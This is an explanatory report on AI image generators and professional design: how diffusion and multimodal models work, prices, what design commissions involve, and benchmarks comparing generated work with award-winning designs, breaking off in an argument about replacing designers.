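# Image generators that produce finished designs from one prompt: effects on professional designers and misuse of realistic images

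## How image generators work and what designers do

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits a picture from a written request, called a prompt, with or without reference pictures. The first widely used generators, in 2022, made striking pictures, but the lettering was gibberish and the hands had too many fingers. The leading systems of late 2026 produce posters, logos, product pictures, app screens and photographs that can pass for professional work, often in seconds and for a few cents. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, people make 4 billion images a week with the company's systems.

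Cheap, convincing generated images matter to people who draw, photograph and lay out pages for a living, and to anyone who takes a photograph as evidence that something happened. How much they matter depends on what a user can control in a generated image and on how much of a designer's job is making pictures.

### Diffusion

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, work by diffusion, and so do many systems of 2026. Training needs a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. A program picks one, say a photograph of a dog on a beach, and mixes in random noise, like the static on an old television. The amount varies from a faint grain to complete static:

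noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

The dog is clearly visible when a is near 1, and only static remains when a is near 0. The program gives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption to a neural network, which predicts the noise. Since the program added the noise itself, it compares the prediction with the actual noise and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the squared error. It repeats this many millions of times. A network can only get good at the task by learning regularities in the pictures, such as the texture of wet fur or the direction in which shadows fall.

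To generate an image, the program reverses this process, starting from pure static. It uses the network to predict the noise in the image, subtracts part of the predicted noise and repeats these steps on the result. After a few dozen rounds, a clean picture remains. Early rounds settle the composition, and later ones the textures. Different starting static produces a different picture, so the same prompt can give ten different posters.

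The prompt steers every one of these rounds. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the words into lists of numbers that the main network draws on as it predicts. Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. They run the network once with the prompt and once without it, and combine the two:

prediction used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

At w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Users of Stable Diffusion commonly set w to about 7, which makes the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less.

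Stable Diffusion made image generation feasible on a home computer by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture and expanding the result at the end. The compressed version contains 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the full picture (512 × 512 pixels in three colours). The compression damages small details, including lettering.

Later diffusion systems refine the earlier method more than they replace it. *Out of the Black Forest*, a news report on the 2024 model FLUX.1 from the German company Black Forest Labs, describes its training method, flow matching, as a form of diffusion. The network learns the direction from static to picture along a straight line, and straighter paths need fewer steps. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* places FLUX 3, from July 2026, in the same family, though it learns from video and sound as well as pictures. Black Forest Labs reasons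 in *FLUX 3* (2026) that each medium supplies something the others lack. For example, a still picture holds spatial structure, and a video adds how things move.

### Image generation inside a general model

In March 2025 OpenAI used a different approach with GPT-4o, the general model then behind ChatGPT. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* reports that OpenAI confirmed GPT-4o makes images in essentially the same way. The model produces a long sequence of tokens, each representing a bit of the image, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. An early version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, calls the resulting product a "natively multimodal language model", meaning one that handles words and pictures in a single network, and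 contrasts it with DALL-E 2 and 3, which it describes as specialised image models. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page similarly describes its image models as built on Gemini, Google's general model.

The practical benefit is that a full language model processes the request, with reference pictures, earlier drafts and the user's complaints about them in the same context as the prompt. Prompts can therefore be longer. OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists limits of 1,000 characters for DALL-E 2, 4,000 for DALL-E 3 and 32,000 for the GPT image models, which is enough for a detailed client document of several thousand words.

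How the newest OpenAI systems work is less clear. Index.vn reported that the company rebuilt the architecture for its April 2026 model and described it as a "GPT for images", but this description does not make clear how the last stage, from tokens to pixels, works.

### Planning before drawing

That April 2026 model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, added a "thinking" mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the system in this mode reasons about the request before it draws, can search the web for current information, and can make several images from one prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that the limit is eight images, that characters and objects are meant to stay the same across them, and that only paying subscribers got this mode. Google's Nano Banana Pro already reasoned before drawing.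 Microsoft added web search to its own generator in September, according to Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6*.

The November 2026 models have a "complexity" setting that controls how much they plan before drawing, separate from the "quality" setting for fine detail. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* compares all three complexity levels on one prompt, for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. At the low and medium levels, a large banner ended up in front of the team. At the high level, the lettering moved into the stands and left the foreground to the players, which is the sort of layout decision a designer makes. The comparison has only one picture per level, chosen by OpenAI, which sells the models. OpenAI adds that more planning may change little when the prompt already fixes the layout.

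A model that accepts images as input can also inspect its own draft and redo it before the user sees anything, but OpenAI still tells developers to check spelling, labels, factual relationships and historical details themselves.

### Lettering, counting and edits

Early generated images had faults that showed they were generated or made them useless to a client. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that two of these faults, garbled text and wrong object counts, such as four objects when the prompt asks for five, are becoming less common in the top models. The outlet that published it belongs to a company that sells image generation, but the trend is easy to confirm by trying the systems.

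The text encoder was a likely cause of misspelling. It takes in words whole or in large fragments, so the image network received the meaning of "bakery" but not its spelling. Handing the job to a language model that can spell helped a great deal, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because diffusion systems got better at lettering too. Stronger text encoders, better captions in the training data and finer detail probably all contributed. The quality of small type still depends on how much computation the user pays for. OpenAI recommends its higher quality settings for dense text, and Black Forest Labs recommends the slower of its two modes for typography.

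Image generators were poor at counting and spatial relations because "five bottles" made the whole picture more bottle-like, and nothing kept count. Planning helps because the system can work out what goes where before it draws. The Decoder tested Images 2.0 with a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut, which tends to defeat systems that rely on familiar associations. The model drew it correctly both with and without thinking. Users can also plan the layout themselves, as in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image*, where they draw a box for each element on an empty canvas.

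Poor editing was the most serious fault for professional use. The simple way to edit with a diffusion model was to add noise to the whole finished picture and remove it again under a new prompt, which could change any part of the image. Changing a jacket to blue, for example, could also alter the person wearing it. DALL-E 2 let users mask the area to repaint. Newer models take the original picture as a reference and reproduce what the prompt doesn't ask to change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presents this as a main improvement of the September release, including over a series of edits. Masks have also returned. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes a brush that marks which pixels may change, and the company promises that the rest will stay intact.

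OpenAI is more cautious about its own models. In a demonstration on an image of a kitchen, both November models turned a circled vase cobalt blue and kept the dried stems in it. The company still advises comparing the rest of the kitchen with the original. Where part of an image must stay identical to the pixel, it recommends pasting the approved edit into the original file, which designers would recognise as ordinary retouching.

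### Releases, prices and volume

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Midjourney, an independent lab, opened its generator to the public that July, and Stable Diffusion followed in August with weights that anyone could download. Some of the people behind Stable Diffusion's technology launched Black Forest Labs in August 2024, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026).

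OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, released in March 2025, went viral and reportedly brought ChatGPT millions of new users (Neowin, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*). Google's Nano Banana series started later that year and put strong competitive pressure on OpenAI. *OpenAI releases new image model* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI's December release came during a company "code red". In the first months of 2026, the two firms traded first place by narrow margins on Image Arena, a public leaderboard. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out on 21 April and took a record lead there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

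New releases have since come out almost every month. Images 2.5 appeared on 8 September, and Images 2.6 followed on 4 November with animated pictures and SVG files, a format for drawings that users can enlarge without losing quality. In China, Alibaba makes the Qwen Image models and ByteDance makes the Seedream series. Rebules counts Qwen Image 2 among the leading systems and recommends it for controlled editing. The newest release is FLUX 3.1 Image, which came out on 3 December.

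Unlike most of these, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, released in October 2026, has downloadable weights. The model has 5.6 billion parameters and accepts up to ten reference images. Move the Needle reports that suitable versions run on consumer graphics hardware with 8 GB of memory. Anyone who downloads the model can generate images without going through a company, which matters for safety filters.

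Prices and speeds are the developers' own figures. ETtoday's *Google AI大更新 最快生圖模型、Omni Flash模型同步推出* (2026) reports them for Google's cheapest model, and The Decoder reports them for GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0.

| Model | Price per image, about 1 megapixel | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3.1 Image (December 2026) | $0.015 fast mode, $0.030 quality mode | 2.7–3.2 seconds; edits 4.0–4.5 |
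| Nano Banana 2 Lite (mid-2026) | about $0.034 | about 4 seconds |
| GPT Image 2 (April 2026) | $0.006 low, $0.053 medium, $0.211 high quality | no figure |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare (November 2026) | depends on tokens used | from 6 seconds at low quality |

OpenAI charges by the token. At its April rate of $30 per million image output tokens, the high-quality square picture works out to about 7,000 tokens and the low-quality one to about 200. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* lists the same rate for the November models, but those models may use more or fewer tokens per picture. Large pictures take longer on every service. Black Forest Labs advertises 16 megapixels in under 15 seconds, but its own chart shows times from 13.0 to 20.5 seconds, depending on the mode and the task.

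The list price also understates the cost of a usable picture. OpenAI advises companies to count failures and retries and to track the "cost per accepted image". If a user keeps one high-quality picture in five, each one kept costs only about a dollar. The larger expense is the time of the person who reviews all five and can judge which to reject.

Use is growing fast. OpenAI's weekly figure was more than 3 billion in September, so it rose by about a third in two months. In India alone, people made over a billion images within a month of the release of Images 2.0, according to Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026). These totals include holiday jokes and 1980s-style self-portraits as well as advertisements, and nobody has published a breakdown showing how many of the images a designer might otherwise have made. A narrower but more informative figure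 comes from Black Forest Labs, which reported in June that its models had made more than 51 million images on Envato, a marketplace for creative materials, roughly a quarter of the images generated there.

### What a design commission involves

OpenAI's guide includes a prompt for the logo of a bakery called Field & Flour. The prompt specifies a warm, simple and timeless mark, in flat shapes without gradients, that is clear at small and large sizes. The generator returns a logo from these requirements, whereas a designer with the same client would start work before the requirements were set and continue after producing a first logo.

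A designer's work begins with the brief, the client's statement of what a design is for, who it is aimed at and what it must contain. Clients seldom provide a complete one. The bakery's owner may ask for "something rustic", and the designer has to find out whether the logo will go on paper bags or on a van, who buys the bread, and what the bakery across the street uses. A ban on gradients makes sense once the designer knows that the bags will be printed in one colour. Somebody has already worked out these details in the sample prompt.

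The designer then develops a concept, an idea that answers the brief. They might propose an ear of wheat that doubles as an ampersand, or plain lettering in the style of old flour sacks, and they usually show the client two or three rough concepts. Execution turns the chosen concept into a finished piece through drawing, photography, typesetting and retouching. Image generators do the most at this stage, which is also the one outsiders picture when they think of design.

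When clients see a design, they usually ask for changes, and contracts often cap the number of revision rounds because the extra work can use up the designer's fee. Part of the designer's skill is interpreting these requests. A client who says "make the name bigger" may mean that the colours around it are too loud. Users of image generators can now mark the changes they want with pinned comments, circles or brush strokes, so changes are quick to make, but deciding which change would satisfy the client still takes time.

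Production files are the files that a printer or web developer receives. A print job may need a PDF with colours separated for the press and a margin for trimming, while a brand needs its logo in several versions and a layered file that the next designer can alter. The GPT-Image-2.6 models produce PNG, JPEG, WebP, SVG and GIF files. SVG is an advance for logos because a designer can edit the shapes, but the models don't produce layered working files or print-ready PDFs. Image size also limits what can be printed. At the usual print resolution of 300 dots per inch, OpenAI's standard portrait picture of 1024 × 1536 pixels covers about 9 by 13 centimetres, while FLUX 3.1's 16 megapixels are enough for an A4 page.

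Last, someone has to be responsible for mistakes, such as a wrong telephone number on ten thousand leaflets. The Field & Flour prompt asks for an "original, non-infringing logo", but that instruction doesn't replace a search of registered trademarks. If a rival bakery objected, its lawyer would write to the business using the logo. Another sample prompt, for an investor slide, asks for "believable" market figures, and OpenAI warns users to check every number, including percentages the model may add without being asked. A professional designer may give a written warranty that the work is original, but people who use a generator have to check the output themselves.

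### The occupations

"Designer" covers several trades, and image generators affect each differently. Graphic designers arrange type, pictures and colour to communicate a message in packaging, posters, reports and brand identities. They often buy the pictures from others, such as illustrators. Clients choose illustrators largely for their personal style, which a prompt with a reference image can now imitate. Illustrators may earn a licence fee for each further use of a picture as well as the original fee.

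Photographers sell attractive pictures that also record something in front of a camera, and image generators can now supply the picture without the record. Couples hiring a wedding photographer need the record, while a company advertising shampoo mostly needs an attractive picture of the bottle on a marble shelf. Black Forest Labs markets FLUX 3.1 for entire product catalogues and for virtual try-on, in which shoppers see clothes on a picture of themselves.

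Interface designers plan how the screens of apps and websites look and how they behave, for example when a payment fails or a blind user navigates by sound. OpenAI's guide shows how to generate a convincing screen for a farmers' market app, but the result is a picture with no working buttons. US labour statistics classify interface designers under computer occupations and group illustrators with painters and sculptors, so employment figures for "designers" can leave out both interface designers and illustrators.

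Each trade has both salaried employees and freelancers. A designer employed by a retailer or an agency earns the same salary however much of their time goes on execution, and the employer normally owns the work. Freelancers sell individual commissions, find their own clients and negotiate who keeps the rights. When a client generates a poster instead of commissioning one, a freelancer loses the fee immediately. An employee may not notice any effect until a colleague leaves and the company does not advertise the job.

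## What counts as a studio-quality design, and how close the systems come

A design has studio quality if a client could publish it as delivered. A client can reject a beautiful poster because it misspells the singer's name, uses the wrong shade of green for the company's brand, or comes in a file the printer can't use. Image generators are excellent at some parts of the job and clearly weaker at others, so saying that they "match professionals" means little without specifying which parts.

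### The parts of quality

Viewers first notice surface finish, such as believable light, clean edges and the right number of fingers. A well-finished image can still fail to match the prompt. A picture of a breakfast table can have perfect steam rising from the coffee but leave out the boiled egg the user asked for. The text can also be wrong in an otherwise good design. If a concert poster gives the date as 13 June and the concert is on the 18th, the band has to reprint it.

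Layout is the arrangement of elements on the page, and hierarchy is the order in which a reader notices them. Someone glancing at a concert poster should notice the band's name first and then the date. A generator can spell every word correctly and still make "doors open at 7" as large as the band's name.

Originality and fit to the brief depend on facts outside the image. Suppose the bakery Field & Flour receives a flawless logo of an ear of wheat in a circle, but two other bakeries in town already use the same motif. The logo won't help customers tell the shops apart. A melting clock would be distinctive, but nobody would guess from it that the shop sells bread. A design can also follow the prompt and still fail the brief, because the prompt itself can be wrong. A hospice manager who types "bright, fun leaflet" may get one that appals the families who read it.

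Editable files and consistency become important once the client has approved a first picture. To move one button in a flat picture of an app screen, a designer has to redraw it or generate the screen again. Ardot, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, instead produces app screens, websites and presentations as editable, reusable parts and can convert them into code (CnTechPost, *Tencent launches AI design tool Ardot with text-to-code support*, 2026). Consistency across a campaign means that the bus-shelter poster, the web banner and the carrier bag visibly belong to the same company. Pictures that are each excellent can still be inconsistent, for example if the mascot's scarf changes colour between them.

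Companies that test generators already assess many of these parts separately. OpenAI's guide for developers has separate tests for following instructions, rendering text, matching a brand's style and pleasing viewers. For edits, it adds a check that everything the user didn't ask to change has stayed the same. *GenAI Benchmarks*, from IMG.LY, which sells design-editing software, covers some of the routine requirements that determine whether a picture is usable. One test specifies exact brand colours and measures how far the main colours of the result differ from them. Another checks whether a background that should be transparent contains stray half-transparent pixels, which would show up as a dirty halo when a designer places the picture on a coloured page.

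### Public preference rankings

The best-known measures of image generators reduce all of this to one vote. *We Ran GPT-Image-2 Against 4 Competitors on 10 Real Pixazo Prompts* (Girdhar, 2026) describes Image Arena, where voters compare two pictures made from the same prompt without knowing which systems made them, and the ranking leaves out ties. GPT Image 2 led there by a record 242 points, with a 93% win rate. On the Elo scale, which such leaderboards commonly use, a 242-point gap means the stronger system should win about 80% of its direct comparisons with the weaker one.

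That lead is big, but popularity varies with the type of picture. In October 2026 the same model ranked third of 25 in another blind arena, according to BudgetPixel's *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026). It came first in the "glamour" category but ninth of 24 in prompt adherence. A client who needs a safety notice would care much more about prompt adherence.

Small leads in model rankings mean very little. 中华网's *拿下四项第一的ArtArk，背后是两个清华人* (2026), a promotional profile on a Chinese news portal, reports the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. ArtArk came first among 38 text-to-image models, on 751,234 votes. It also came first in image editing, with 1,341.2 points to the runner-up's 1,339.0. If those are ordinary Elo points, ArtArk would win only 50.3% of direct comparisons with the runner-up.

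Girdhar, whose company Pixazo sells image generation, objects that the arena's prompts are generic and unlike those of paying users. A more basic limitation is that the voters have no client and nothing to publish. They pick which of two posters they prefer, usually without knowing whether either would sell tickets, and never open the file.

### Generated designs against prize winners

Chen, Li and colleagues tried to measure design ability more directly with their benchmark *DesignTaste* (November 2026). They gave six image generators the kind of open brief a designer gets and compared the results with prize-winning work on the same subject.

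The researchers took 100 posters from the 2025 edition of 100 Beste Plakate, a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 333 works from the 2026 ADC Annual Awards, which cover packaging, books, illustration, advertising and other fields. Since the original briefs weren't available, they used the language model gpt-6.1-sol to reconstruct a brief from each winning image and the public information about it. Each brief had to state the subject and purpose but leave the composition, colours and lettering open. For example, one called for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal that presented the event as a collective swim and made clear that participants need a ticket. The model then checked the briefs, and the researchers revised those the check left unresolved.

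Each generator made one image per brief. For 30 of the ADC tasks, at least one generator refused on content grounds, which left 303 ADC tasks, or 403 tasks with the posters. The language model judged all 2,821 images one at a time, without being told who made them or which had won a prize. It scored each image from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, on five dimensions. The table shows the average scores for posters, multiplied by ten.

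| Posters (100 briefs) | Theme | Originality | Organisation | Aesthetics | Completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 80.4 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 82.3 | 80.4 | 78.3 |
| ArtArk | 82.7 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 80.9 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 79.9 | 65.4 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 80.2 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
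| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 79.2 | 61.5 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 77.9 | 61.8 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 72.4 |

All six generators scored higher than the prize winners on visual organisation but lower on originality, mostly by more than 11 points. The differences in theme, aesthetics and completion were small for every system except Seedream.

For the ADC works, Chen and colleagues kept the same five labels but gave the judge different instructions. The judge assessed use of the medium under "visual organisation" and communication with the audience under "formal completion". The columns below are named after what the judge assessed.

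| ADC works (303 briefs) | Fit to task | Concept | Use of medium | Craft | Communication | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 81.3 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| ArtArk | 83.6 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 84.0 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 84.0 | 73.3 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 82.9 | 70.7 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
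| Nano Banana Pro | 81.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 78.3 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 72.6 |

Again, every generator scored lower than the prize winners on the idea itself, by 4 to 15 points, and the best generators roughly matched or beat the winners on everything else. In both sets, only ArtArk had a higher overall average than the winners.

### How the weights decide the winner

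The overall score depends on how much each dimension counts. Chen and colleagues used weights of 2, 3, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, in the order of the columns, so originality makes up 30% of the total:

score = 10 × (2 × theme + 3 × originality + 1.5 × organisation + 2 × aesthetics + 1.5 × completion) / 10

In an invented example, a generated poster gets marks of 8, 6, 9, 8 and 9, and a human one gets 8, 9, 8, 8 and 8. The generated poster scores 16 + 18 + 13.5 + 16 + 13.5 = 77, and the human poster scores 16 + 27 + 12 + 16 + 12 = 83. Leaving out originality and rescaling by the remaining weights, which add up to 7, raises the generated poster's score to 84.3 and lowers the human poster's to 80, which reverses their order.

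The real results are just as sensitive to the weight given to originality. ArtArk's average falls below the prize winners' if originality counts for more than about 43% of the total on posters, or 36% on the ADC works. There is no single correct weight. Originality might deserve 5% for a supermarket's weekly offers, while a theatre that wants people to talk about its new season might put it above 50%. The marks on each dimension are therefore more informative than the overall ranking.

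ArtArk's lead on the ADC works is also only 0.4 points. One extra mark for fit to the task on every fifth image would produce it. Task by task, ArtArk scored higher than the winning work 148 times and lower 141 times, with 14 ties. Its lead was clearer on the posters, where it scored higher 57 times and lower 35 times. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst also scored slightly higher than the winning works on the 95 ADC tasks that came with an official project description.

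### Who made the benchmark

Another reason for caution about ArtArk's first place is that its makers almost certainly designed the contest. The code for DesignTaste is in a repository under the name ArtArk-AI. The paper's first author, Zhou Chen, and one of its two corresponding authors, JiaXiang Li, are both from the Research Institute of Tsinghua University in Shenzhen. 中华网 names Li Jiaxiang as chief executive and Chen Zhou as chief technology officer of the company that makes ArtArk, and adds that Chen holds a post at the same institute. 中金在线's *谁在定义AI设计的新入口？* (2026) also links the company to ArtArk. The paper has no declaration of interest and introduces ArtArk only as one of six leading commercial models.

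ArtArk's developers know what it does well, and they chose the dimensions, the weights, the judge and the wording of the prompts. Those choices could favour ArtArk even if nobody falsified a mark, so the comparison with its rivals should count for little until someone unconnected repeats it. The originality result is more credible because it applies to their own product and they had no commercial reason to want it.

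### What the comparison leaves out

The contest favours each side in different ways. Juries had picked the human works from a year's entries, partly for their originality, while each generator got one attempt. A designer using a generator would make twenty images and keep the best, which would probably narrow the gap.

However, the judge saw only the first picture on each winner's official page, which might be a detail or a film still, while the generators made images to stand alone. This may explain some odd scores. A prize-winning advertisement for Squarespace's domain names got 65, and ArtArk's answer to the same brief got 87. Perhaps the jury honoured a campaign whose idea emerges over several pictures, or perhaps the judge missed the joke. A test with one still image per brief can't measure consistency across a campaign, and it doesn't assess editable files.

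All six generators scored below the prize-winning designs in packaging, illustration, typography, and magazine and newspaper design. In photography, four of the six scored slightly above the winners. Five of the six also scored higher in architecture and interiors, by 2 to 4 points, but the task there was much easier for the generators because their rooms only had to look good from one angle, while the winning rooms had to have plumbing and stay within a budget.

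### How designers judge, and whether an AI judge can replace them

DesignTaste relied on one AI judge and no human designers. It defends this choice by citing cost and reproducibility, and suggests evaluation by designers as a next step. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had already collected the kind of evidence needed to assess such a judge, though for older systems.

The researchers recruited ten professional designers with 4 to 10 years of experience, paid them about $90 an hour, and divided them into two groups of five. The designers judged images from four generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The prompts described everyday commercial jobs, such as flyers, invitations, presentations, Instagram posts and logos. For each prompt, a designer compared the four images two at a time, without knowing which system made them, and the researchers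 turned the six choices into a ranking.

One group judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference and whether the colours, element positions and text matched the prompt. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts.

The designers also checked for errors in the images they had judged for overall preference. A minor error was an element that differed from what the prompt intended, and a major error was something unrelated to the request. For these systems, which date from late 2025 and early 2026, about 55% of the ratings recorded no error, 35% a minor one and 10% a major one. Designers' thresholds for a major error varied widely, with one reporting major errors in 3% of images and another in 26%.

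The designers' rankings also agreed only modestly. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between designers, τ averaged 0.10 for colour harmony and 0.22 for correct text, which means two designers agreed on about 55% of pairs for colour harmony and 61% for text, compared with 50% by chance. Across all criteria, the five designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, compared with 6% if they had voted at random, and split three to two on 47%.

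The designers still agreed more than chance would produce on every criterion, and Zhu and colleagues found no sign of rival camps with opposite tastes. The pattern fits a weak common standard with a lot of personal variation around it. In their comparison with other studies, the designers agreed about as much as ordinary people do about films, and less than people do about the quality of photographic images. Agreement may have been low partly because the four generators were close in quality, since a panel would surely agree more readily when comparing a good poster with a dreadful one.

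AI judges did much worse. Zhu and colleagues tested six open-weight models that can read images and three programs built to score pictures. They agreed with the majority of the designers on between 49.9% and 54.3% of pairs, so even the best did barely better than chance. A major weakness was that the models often chose the same side again after the researchers swapped the two images, and so picked a different design. This happened on 44% of pairs for the steadiest model and 87% for the least steady. On the pairs where a model chose the same design both times, agreement with the designers rose to between 55% and 66%.

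Models from larger companies have also often disagreed with people, at least in earlier generations. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), which covers generated images in general and not just design, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human choices on 63% of image pairs and GPT-4o on 60%.

These figures don't transfer directly to DesignTaste. Its judge is far more capable than any of the models above, and nobody has published how often it agrees with designers. It also worked differently. *GenArena* (2026) distinguishes between AI judges that compare two images and those that mark one image on an absolute scale. DesignTaste used absolute marks, so position couldn't affect the result. But absolute marks bunch together. Four of the six generators got exactly 74 for the Vienna swimming poster, and a designer probably wouldn't find all four equally good.

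Averaging over hundreds of images removes most of a judge's random error but not a consistent bias. The prize-winning posters got their lowest mark, 70.1, for visual organisation, and every generator beat them on it. This may be because many of the posters break the usual rules of layout on purpose and the judge preferred conventional order, although it was instructed to accept deliberate roughness. That seems more plausible than prize-winning posters being badly organised.

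The originality gap is harder to explain that way. A judge biased towards conventional order should favour the generators, yet this one gave all six lower marks for originality, on posters and ADC works alike. Generators also learn what pictures of a given kind usually look like, which could plausibly explain the gap. But TASTE had no criterion for originality, so it offers no evidence on whether designers agree about it or whether an AI judge can recognise it. The gap is probably real, but the difference in points is not a precise measure of its size.

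### Layout, type and vector files

DesignTaste and TASTE both dealt with finished pictures. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the design work behind them, with 49 tasks based on templates from a commercial design platform. The templates came with their full structure, including the position, layer and font of each element, so the researchers could, for example, remove a headline and check whether a model put it back in a sensible place. They called a task unsolved if the best model scored below 80%, a threshold they chose with design experts because a designer usually has to correct even an error of a few pixels by hand.

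Text was the main weakness when models created a whole layout from a description. Text-recognition software could read about 73% of the required strings in the images from Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and 75% in those from GPT-Image-1.5. The rest were wrong or illegible, although the software may have missed some decorative lettering that a person could read. Still, a flyer typically has a name, a date, an address and a price, and an error in any one of them makes it unusable.

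General models also had trouble analysing existing designs. GPT-5.4 recognised the page's proportions 94% of the time, but its counts of the elements in a layout were off by almost six on average, when a typical layout had twelve. No model could reliably locate each element. In one case, GPT-5.4 was asked to order the elements from front to back, and its answer would have put the text behind the background.

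When the models placed one missing element in an otherwise finished layout, an AI judge preferred their version to the original in at most 31% of cases. When several elements were missing, it preferred their version in 17% to 33% of cases. The models tended to treat each element separately, so two related menu labels could end up far apart or in the wrong order.

Resizing is one of the most tedious jobs in a studio, because a campaign needs the same design in phone-screen, square and banner formats. Deganutti and colleagues had two generators turn 13 tall designs into square ones, and people checked the results. GPT-Image-1.5 kept the text correct in all 13 but kept all the main elements in only three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image kept all the main elements every time and got the text right in 12. The sample is tiny, but it shows another problem with AI judges. The judge preferred GPT-Image-1.5's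 version to the human designer's in eight cases, and at least five of those eight versions were missing a main element.

Editing caused similar damage. When the researchers supplied a picture to fill a gap in a layout, both generators sometimes altered the picture or its surroundings. A designer would place the original file without changing it.

The typography tasks covered details such as font, size, weight and letter spacing. The vector tasks, which used formats such as SVG, required the models to repair the code of existing drawings and write code for new ones. Deganutti and colleagues list perceiving fine details of typography and writing faithful vector code among the abilities that remained largely unsolved, while the models handled the general meaning of a design much better.

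These results are for models from early 2026 and almost certainly understate what the leading systems can do now. OpenAI has since released three major image models, the latest with SVG output. But an SVG file that displays perfectly can still be tedious to edit if it consists of hundreds of untidy shapes with no logical grouping. Nobody appears to have repeated the vector and layout tests on the November models, so how much of this gap remains is unclear.

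### Generated pictures against photographs

The systems come closest to studio quality in photography, where the picture itself is most of what the client buys. Everypixel, a company that sells access to image generators, ran a blind test in August 2026. Rebules reports that thirteen production professionals made 863 comparisons across 48 commercial scenes, choosing between real photographs and images from GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2 Klein 9B.

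GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but there was no clear winner when the professionals compared the two directly. On photographic plausibility, the real photographs got 51.7% of the preferences in that comparison. These results are compatible because the overall ranking also counts results against the weaker generators. The direct result doesn't prove that the two are equal. If the 863 comparisons were spread evenly over the six possible pairings, each pairing had about 144, which gives a margin of error of around 8 percentage points. The professionals might prefer photographs 58% of the time, or generated images 55% of the time, and a test of this size could miss it.

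An earlier test by the same company came closer to the definition of studio quality. In Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark*, four reviewers examined 34 images by GPT Image 2 and found it ready for use without retouching in nine of 13 types of work. Rebules adds that it averaged 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt, and that its strongest areas included product photography, packaging and portraits. However, the test covered fewer than three images per type on average, and Everypixel earns money when readers decide to use the model. An image that needs no retouching can also misrepresent the product, for example by showing a shampoo bottle with a cap the manufacturer doesn't make.

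### The missing comparison with ordinary work

Prize-winning designs are a demanding standard, and most clients never buy anything like them. A dentist who needs an appointment card is choosing between a generator, a template and a local freelancer, whose card wouldn't win a prize either. A generator that scores within a few points of the year's best posters in DesignTaste might well score higher than the average commissioned poster.

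No one seems to have tested that inference with a blind comparison of generated designs and ordinary commissioned work. Each existing study lacks part of such a test. TASTE used everyday jobs and professional judges but included no human designs. Graphic-Design-Bench included ordinary commercial templates but used an AI judge for the overall comparison with them. Everypixel used professional judges and human work, but only for photographs. IMG.LY plans to ask an expert panel whether they would ship an image after no more than five minutes of cleanup, which is close to the question a studio manager asks, but the results are pending.

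A fair test would give the same real brief to several freelancers at their normal fee and to someone using a generator, and let the client choose without knowing which was which. It would also check whether the chosen design can be printed, since the client can't tell from a picture whether the file is usable. And it would record how long the person using the generator spent writing prompts, rejecting images and correcting mistakes. If that person is a trained designer, the test shows what a designer can do with the system, and a business owner working alone might get a very different result.

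## Replacing a task and replacing a designer

If anyone can get a good poster from one prompt, it seems obvious that designers will have less work. The argument has four premises:

1. The generated image is what the client wanted to buy.
2. The client can specify and judge it without a designer.
3. The client can use it as freely as commissioned work.
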